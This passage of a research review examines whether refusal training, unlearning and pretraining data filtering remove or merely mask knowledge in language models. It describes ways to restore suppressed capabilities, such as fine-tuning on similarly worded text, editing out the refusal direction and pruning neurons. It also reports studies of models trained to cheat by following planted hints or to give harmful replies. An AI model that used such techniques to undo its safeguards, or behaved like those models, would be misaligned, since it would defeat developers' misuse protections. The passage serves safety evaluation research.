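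O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Extra training steps cost little, so the researchers think an attacker may be limited mainly by the supply of suitable text. The text they used and its test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

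The researchers' most useful comparison for the question of masking was to fine-tune the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not change, but the protection quickly failed in an unfiltered model whose knowledge had been suppressed by circuit breaking. Since both received the same text, the difference must come from what pretraining had left in the weights. The masking hypothesis predicts this result for a suppressed model, and the filtered models serve as a control, showing that models without the knowledge respond differently.

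Two other results show that a model's score can rise even if it lacks the knowledge being tested. Small changes to the activations, calculated from 32 practice questions, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but didn't help when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the changes gave the models a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often went up too, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after an intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model recovered knowledge, even if the intervention contained no true facts.

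The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which acted as a mimic.

The filtered models are small and had no refusal training. Filters also miss some of the text they target, so "absent" here means nearly absent. O'Brien and colleagues note that in other studies, filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models less toxic. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which don't depend on particular facts. Refusal is also a propensity, so a filtered model is a good control for what a refusing model knows but not for how firmly it refuses.

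### Unlearning and the withheld-facts test

The locked and filtered models are at opposite ends of a scale. Unlearned models belong somewhere between them, but where is disputed, because unlearning is meant to delete knowledge and may only hide it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose an exact standard for deletion. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed it, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the answer were the other year. In symbols,

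$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights after it, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can check this directly, so researchers devised a test. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts, 628 in all, and tested it on the other 157. In the Brindle case, the tester would retrain the model on the boiling time and the descaling procedure, then ask for the tank size, which those examples don't contain.

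"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Because the original model was also retrained, learning the test format gave the unlearned models no advantage in this comparison.

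The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery of 88 percent would mean a score of 70.4 percent. But guessing alone would score 25 percent, which the ratio would count as a recovery of 31 percent. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores, the unlearned model would have recovered 45.4 of 55 points, or about 83 percent, which is still most of what the original model knew.

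Deeb and Roger also included controls of both kinds. They tested a model that had never seen the names and birth years they had invented. After retraining on some of them, it scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not far above chance, so the facts were independent of one another. In a second experiment, they built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught half of its layers the birth years until it scored 98 percent, froze those layers, and trained the other half to suppress the answers, which cut the score to 35 percent. Retraining on some of the birth years quickly brought the score on the others back to 83 percent.

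The test doesn't always recover the removed knowledge. When a model had learned the invented birth years through fine-tuning and two of the methods then removed them, the recovery rate was under 35 percent, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. The dangerous knowledge that worries developers comes mostly from pretraining, and knowledge from pretraining survived the removal methods.

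If methods designed to delete pretrained knowledge left most of it in place, refusal training, which only aims to change the model's replies, probably left at least as much. The retraining test would miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The test also can't be used for skills, because practising part of a skill such as programming teaches the rest.

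### Sentence form as a driver of recovery

Harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. A common earlier explanation was that text on a related topic reminds the model of what it had forgotten.

Researchers took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, trained it to forget ten of them, and then asked it for those ten authors' full names. They compared two kinds of harmless fine-tuning text. One asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names in the same wording. In one comparison, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names at any point, while the similarly worded questions restored 70 to 80 percent of them after 23 or more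 steps.

A control model that had never seen the ten authors stayed at zero with both kinds of text, so the text didn't contain the names. Yoon and colleagues explain that the names came back because unlearning had mostly made the forgotten answers' similar opening ("The full name of the author is...") improbable and left the names largely intact. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model gave the correct name about 90 percent of the time. When they had it unlearn questions in many different wordings, the names stopped coming back.

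An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that training on more closely related text restored more of a model's lost capabilities. But its sets of text differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. With equal training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared, and in a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the character.

This finding also makes the speed of recovery a poor measure of how much knowledge is left. A model might recover after training on ten examples that share the wording of its training data, but not after training on a thousand that don't. Deeb and Roger's low recovery rates for invented birth years are open to the same doubt, since they used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining. The finding doesn't undermine their high rates, because familiar wording can't give a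 model a year it never learned. A badly matched format would make 88 percent an underestimate.

Scientific articles did not restore the capability in the filtered models, but the same articles did restore it in unfiltered models where it had been suppressed. This makes it much less likely that the articles failed on the filtered models only because they look nothing like test questions.

### Where refusal-trained models fall

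Yoon and colleagues also come closest to measuring refusal training on this scale. Instead of unlearning, they used two methods to train the model that had learned the fictitious authors to reply with a refusal. The names disappeared sooner than with unlearning. After the similarly worded fine-tuning, the names came back almost completely within a few steps, faster and more fully than in the unlearned models. Yoon and colleagues conclude that such training often masks information without erasing it.

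This is stronger evidence than a rise in compliance, because the researchers counted an answer only if it contained the exact name, and the model without the authors never produced one. The evidence is also narrow, because it concerns at most ten names that fine-tuning had put into an older model, and the refusals were to questions about invented people, not harmful requests.

| Model | Capability | After text without the answers | After text on the subject |
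|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Present | Demonstrations from other domains usually unlocked it | One demonstration for long answers, a few hundred for multiple choice |
| Trained to refuse (Yoon and colleagues) | Disputed | Almost full recovery in a few steps | Not tested with the names themselves |
| Unlearned (Deeb and Roger) | Disputed | At least 88 percent recovery on withheld facts | Not tested with the withheld facts |
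| Filtered (O'Brien and colleagues) | Nearly absent | No change | Strong resistance over 300 million tokens |

Refusal-trained models appear to be close to the locked models and far from the filtered ones. But the rows come from different models, tests and kinds of text, and the findings about wording show that such differences can matter a lot. The gap between a few steps and 10,000 is too large for wording alone to explain, though the order of the top three rows could easily change.

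None of these studies compared the relevant models directly. Deeb and Roger applied the withheld-facts test to unlearning, not to refusals of harmful requests. Taylor and colleagues removed refusals from locked models, but something other than refusal hid the capability in those models. O'Brien and colleagues did not use any refusal-trained models. There is less evidence about skills than about facts, because the withheld-facts test can't measure skills.

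This comparison can be made directly, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. A researcher could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training and keep a copy of the unfiltered model without it. The researcher could then take a set of facts unrelated to one another, fine-tune all three models on some of them, phrased in several ways, and test the models on the rest. If the unfiltered model with refusal training did as well as the copy without it, the training probably did not remove knowledge of those facts. If it scored between that copy and the filtered model, the gap between it and the copy would roughly measure how much knowledge the training removed.

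## Whether restored behaviour runs on the old machinery

Suppose the Brindle model states the right tank size again after some fine-tuning. The answer may come from the weights that produced it before refusal training, or from weights that the fine-tuning has just changed. Lewis's example of a glass that swaps one causal basis for another when struck suggests a test. If refusal training masked the capability, the restored answers should depend on the same parts of the network as the original ones. If it removed the capability, they may depend on different parts.

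### Comparing the parts before and after

A developer who has a copy of the model from before refusal training can find the components that its answer about the tank size depended on, then disable the same components in the restored model. If the restored model still gives the right tank size, the answer now comes from other components.

If the restored model fails too, she should also teach the ignorant model the manual and disable the same components there, because those components may handle every question about kettles, including questions about facts the model has only just learned. The restored model's failure is evidence that it relies on the old machinery only if the ignorant model can still answer from the manual.

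She could also blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{restored}}$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α runs from 0 to 1. Lubana and colleagues found in 2023 that if every blend along this line performs well, the two models rely on similar features. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) applied this idea to unlearned models and to models retrained from scratch. Most unlearning methods kept general performance close to the retrained model's, but only one of them produced a model that was internally similar by this measure, so two models can perform alike and still work differently. The method may be less informative for a restored model, because a little fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the blends might perform well whatever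 the mechanism.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained tiny networks to compress 16 input features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reporting one feature, B. On a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the suppressed output scored 0.505. Restoring one number, a constant that sets how strong a signal must be before the output responds, raised the score to 0.815. One number can't hold much information, so most of what the network needed to detect B was still there.

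That result holds only when the squeezing step stays fixed during suppression. When Samanta and colleagues let it change at the same rate as the rest, restoring the constant left the score at 0.501, and a simple probe of the four numbers did little better. Both networks had gone equally silent about B, and only one of them had kept a usable signal. The researchers also found that training the other 15 outputs could weaken B even without any training on B itself. If large models behave similarly, this is one way in which refusal training could wear down a capability that its examples never exercise. (More flexible probes did still find traces of B, so even the weakened signal hadn't vanished.)

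Their negative control is also worth copying. A different repair raised the B output strongly, but raised it even more when the input contained only the opposing feature A, and the detection score fell to 0.159. Someone who checked only that the output had come back would have recorded a recovery. A tester who counts compliant replies without checking them could make the same mistake.

### Jain and colleagues' wrappers

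The idea that fine-tuning puts a thin layer over intact skills comes in large part from experiments on networks small enough to analyze in detail. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied networks that count letters in a string. They built some directly from a program, so they knew exactly how the counting worked, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

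In the main experiment, a network learned to count a's, with much less practice at counting b's. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's. Many of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so the network could take the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. With four a's, the shortcut gives five, which is right if the string has five b's but wrong if it has nine. The fine-tuned network also did badly when asked to count a's, as though it had lost the old skill.

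Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, and they looked for it by pruning (deleting parts of the network). After a gentle fine-tuning run, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while performance on the new task fell. This is stronger evidence that the original ability survived than recovery through further training, because deletion can't add a new skill to the network.

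The researchers chose the neurons by their effect on the old task, so the choice supplied some information. Picking 10 neurons out of 1,000, for instance, can supply at most about 78 bits, which seems too little to build a counting procedure that works on new strings.

They also trained a probe on each layer and could usually read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activations. The count was harder to read when they fine-tuned with larger steps and the network had little earlier practice with b. They define a network as having a capability if a simple readout at some layer gives the right result, even if the network's own output never does. This definition is looser than Harding and Sharadin's, which requires the network to succeed when it attempts the task.

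Finally, they fine-tuned the networks back towards counting a's. Networks that had practised b well in pretraining recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A control network that had learned to count only b needed 4,500, and succeeded only with the larger step size. The shortcut networks needed only a third fewer steps than the control, although pruning had shown that a very small change was enough to restore their old skill, so speed of recovery was again a poor guide to how much of the skill was left.

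For something closer to refusal training, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories and then trained them not to write stories with a twist. Most of these models went on writing twists fairly often, which makes their later recovery hard to interpret. Two of them started the reverse training at 12 percent, level with a control model that had never seen a twist:

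| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid twists, larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to avoid twists, smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists were ahead at first, but the control caught up. The difference was clearer on the other measure, how well each model predicted stories with twists. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a level that the controls never did.

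Matching models on behaviour doesn't remove such a head start. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a once-capable model to behave like one that had never had the capability. The once-capable model still recovered the capability faster. Something remained in its weights, but the faster recovery doesn't show whether it was the whole capability or a useful fragment.

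### Refusal that came back by another route

Behaviour can also return quickly when its old basis is gone. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes an experiment on models trained to label names in text. The researchers deleted the neurons that encoded important concepts, and retraining restored the models' performance within a few passes through the data. Concepts that had been in later layers now appeared in earlier ones, in neurons that carried a blend of old and new concepts. This is reconstitution, though its speed alone could have suggested unmasking.

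Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found something similar for refusal itself. They edited the weights of five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, to suppress the refusal direction. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 percent on average. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instructions and answers, of which they estimate about 0.1 percent were refusals. Refusals rose to 61 percent on average, with Llama 3 8B reaching 45 percent and Qwen 3 14B reaching 86 percent.

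The obvious explanation would be that training simply undid the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this by measuring the strength of the weights along the refusal direction before the edit, after it, and after fine-tuning:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{strength after fine-tuning} - \text{strength after the edit}}{\text{original strength} - \text{strength after the edit}}$$

A value of 1 means fine-tuning fully restored the original strength, and 0 means it restored none. Refusal averaged 0.01 after this fine-tuning. By a second measure, training reversed less than 1 percent of the edit in every run, so the models were refusing again even though the edit was still almost entirely in place.

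Glass and colleagues leave open whether the models had developed a new mechanism for refusing. They didn't trace whether the models were reusing other existing circuits or building new ones, and they didn't suppress the refusal direction a second time, which would have shown whether the recovered refusals still depended on it. Fine-tuning had changed the weights along that direction about three times as much as along random ones, in a pattern almost unrelated to the one that the edit removed. So a refusal might now bypass the direction, or might still use it but get its signal from different inputs.

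Some evidence suggests that much of the old machinery survived. The edit targeted the last part of the process and may not have affected the recognition of harm, which is a separate signal in several model families. The share of refusals in the new data was also only about a fiftieth of the share that Bianchi and colleagues had used to teach refusal. But the researchers had no control model that had never learned to refuse, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 61 percent was learned from the new data.

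Reinforcement learning, by contrast, left refusals at 7 percent. Glass and colleagues think it gave a weaker signal against compliance. They warn against attributing the difference to the method, because the two kinds of training used different data and settings.

### How well suppression lasts

A suppressed behaviour's absence through a lot of further training may look like evidence of removal. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this persistence in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One kind of model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. The other was trained on insecure code and gave harmful replies to many kinds of open-ended prompts.

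The researchers suppressed each behaviour with several methods, including supervised fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and PEARL, their own variant of GRPO. PEARL also starts the model partway through bad replies and rewards it for recovering, which it rarely gets to practise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

They then tried to restore the misbehaviour by training the suppressed models either on more of the data that had taught it or on 6,000 unrelated worked reasoning examples. These are the rates of misbehaviour for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For harmful replies, the GRPO and PEARL runs began with a short supervised stage.

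| Method | Follows hints | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 reasoning examples | Gives harmful replies | After 18,000 examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL lasted best in most settings, but on the smaller Qwen 3 4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 examples of cheating. Unlearning by pushing the model away from the bad examples did poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, which still followed 44.7 percent of the hints immediately afterwards.

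The reasoning examples are the more informative test of masking because they contained no hints, so they couldn't have taught the model to follow them. Hint-following still roughly doubled after training on them. But the original model already followed 26.1 percent of hints before researchers trained it to cheat, so the training on reasoning examples may have restored this ordinary susceptibility rather than the added cheating. The harmful replies did not return after training on reasoning examples.

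For the insecure code, the baseline is again the original model, which had never gone through the insecure-code training. Training on 18,000 examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 26.5 percent. The suppressed models all ended with lower rates. If suppression had left the misbehaviour intact and only weakly masked, they should have relapsed faster than a model learning it for the first time. The once-capable model in Lee and colleagues' experiment did relapse faster.

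That doesn't prove that the misbehaviour was gone, since strong masking can also make a behaviour hard to restore. The behaviours that He and colleagues studied are also tendencies more than capabilities. Any model that can answer a multiple-choice question can pick the wrong option, so there was nothing comparable to the Brindle manual for training to remove.

### Which disposition is the mask

Every argument so far has treated refusal as a mask over harmful capabilities. Recent work on specialist models suggests that refusal can itself be masked. Developers often train a general model further to make it good at mathematics or medicine, and it then tends to refuse harmful requests less often. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training masks refusal without removing it. Wang makes the same claim in a talk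 on the work, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*.

Li and colleagues give the kind of evidence that others give for hidden capabilities. Adding safety reminders or sample refusals to the prompt made two reasoning models safer but somewhat worse at mathematics. Deleting neurons that mattered for reasoning also made them safer, while deleting 20 percent of neurons at random did not. Their method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights to make a model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of its pruned version. On one standard set of harmful requests, it cut the rate of harmful replies from 33 percent to zero in a reasoning model built on Llama. That model's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 88 to 87 percent. In a medical model, the rate of harmful replies fell from 66 to 6 percent.

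If a refusing model answers after a small change, then refusal was masking the answer. By the same reasoning, if a specialist model refuses after a small change, its specialism was masking the refusal. But a model can't both refuse a request and fulfil it, so whichever tendency wins will block the other, and it is unclear what justifies calling one of them the mask.

If dispositions are intrinsic, training order can't determine which one is masked, because two models could have identical weights and different histories, and the same disposition must be masked in both. Pretraining supplied the knowledge, refusal training came next, and specialist training came last, so each stage could mask what came before. Knowing this order can help a tester decide where to look, but little more.

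Dependence gives a better answer where it applies. In the letter-counting networks, the shortcut used the old count of a's, so deleting the old count would break the shortcut, but deleting the shortcut could leave the old count working. This one-way dependence justifies calling the shortcut a wrapper. Refusal in the Brindle model probably doesn't depend on the manual in that way. The model could still decline questions about the kettle if someone erased the tank size from its weights, and if the masking hypothesis is right, it would keep the tank size if someone removed the refusals. Each can block the other without needing it, so "mask" here only marks which of the two a tester is asking about. That seems harmless, since a developer worried about misuse asks what lies behind the refusals, while one who has just trained a medical model asks what has happened to the refusals.

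The symmetry is incomplete, because the return of a refusal proves less than the return of a fact. Even a base model can continue a refusal, so a model that begins refusing after a reminder may have recovered its old refusal training, or it may have followed an instruction that any competent model could follow. A reminder to be helpful cannot supply a tank size the model doesn't know. The claim that the Brindle manual survived is therefore much easier to refute, and more informative if true, than the claim that a model can still refuse.

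Li and colleagues ran their prompting and pruning experiments on models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoner. They describe that series as not built on safety-trained models, so it is unclear what "original" refusal mechanism the reasoning training could have masked. Their pruning method also spared neurons that mattered for a set of safe replies to harmful requests, and they chose its settings by how safe the pruned model became. The pruned model was therefore likely to refuse more, whether or not it already had a masked refusal mechanism. A control model with no earlier refusal training would help. Researchers could also test a specialist whose parent is known, such as OpenThinker 7B, which Li and colleagues describe as built on a safety-trained Qwen model. They could then check whether its recovered refusals depend on the same components as the parent's.

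### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

When a capability returns, the tester has to tell three possibilities apart, and no single measurement distinguishes all three. The following figures are invented and assume that she trains the refusing Brindle model on ten questions and tests it on 190 others. They also assume that, after the same training, an intact model would score 80 percent and the ignorant model would score 30 percent.

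| What happened | Refusals suppressed, no training | After training on ten questions | After also disabling the original components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Reconstitution from preserved parts | 45% | 70% | Somewhere between 30% and 70% |
| Teaching | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The best evidence of unmasking is a correct answer that appears after a change containing no information about the subject, such as rewording the question or suppressing the refusal signal. A control model that never learned the material should not improve after the same change. The answer should also fail when the tester disables the components it depended on before refusal training. Without this last test, the tester can still conclude that the refusing model had the knowledge, but not that it uses the same components as before to answer.

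A model that rebuilds the behaviour from preserved parts gets many answers wrong once it stops refusing. It then improves after far fewer examples than the ignorant model would need, including on questions the examples don't cover. Disabling the original components should impair it, but perhaps only partly, since other components now do some of the work. The refusals in Glass and colleagues' edited models may be a case of this, in which the deleted part stayed deleted and other parts carried on. Because suppressing refusal can itself cause wrong answers, the tester should suppress it in the same way in the intact copy and measure how much accuracy that copy loses.

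A model that needed teaching knows only what the examples taught it and what follows from them. In the table, it would get the ten trained questions right and do no better than the ignorant model on the other 190. This pattern is clearest for unrelated facts. For a skill, the tester has to compare how quickly the two models learn. If the model learns no faster than the ignorant one, she has no evidence that refusal training left anything behind. But the shortcut networks still needed two-thirds as many steps as their control, even though their old skill was almost untouched.
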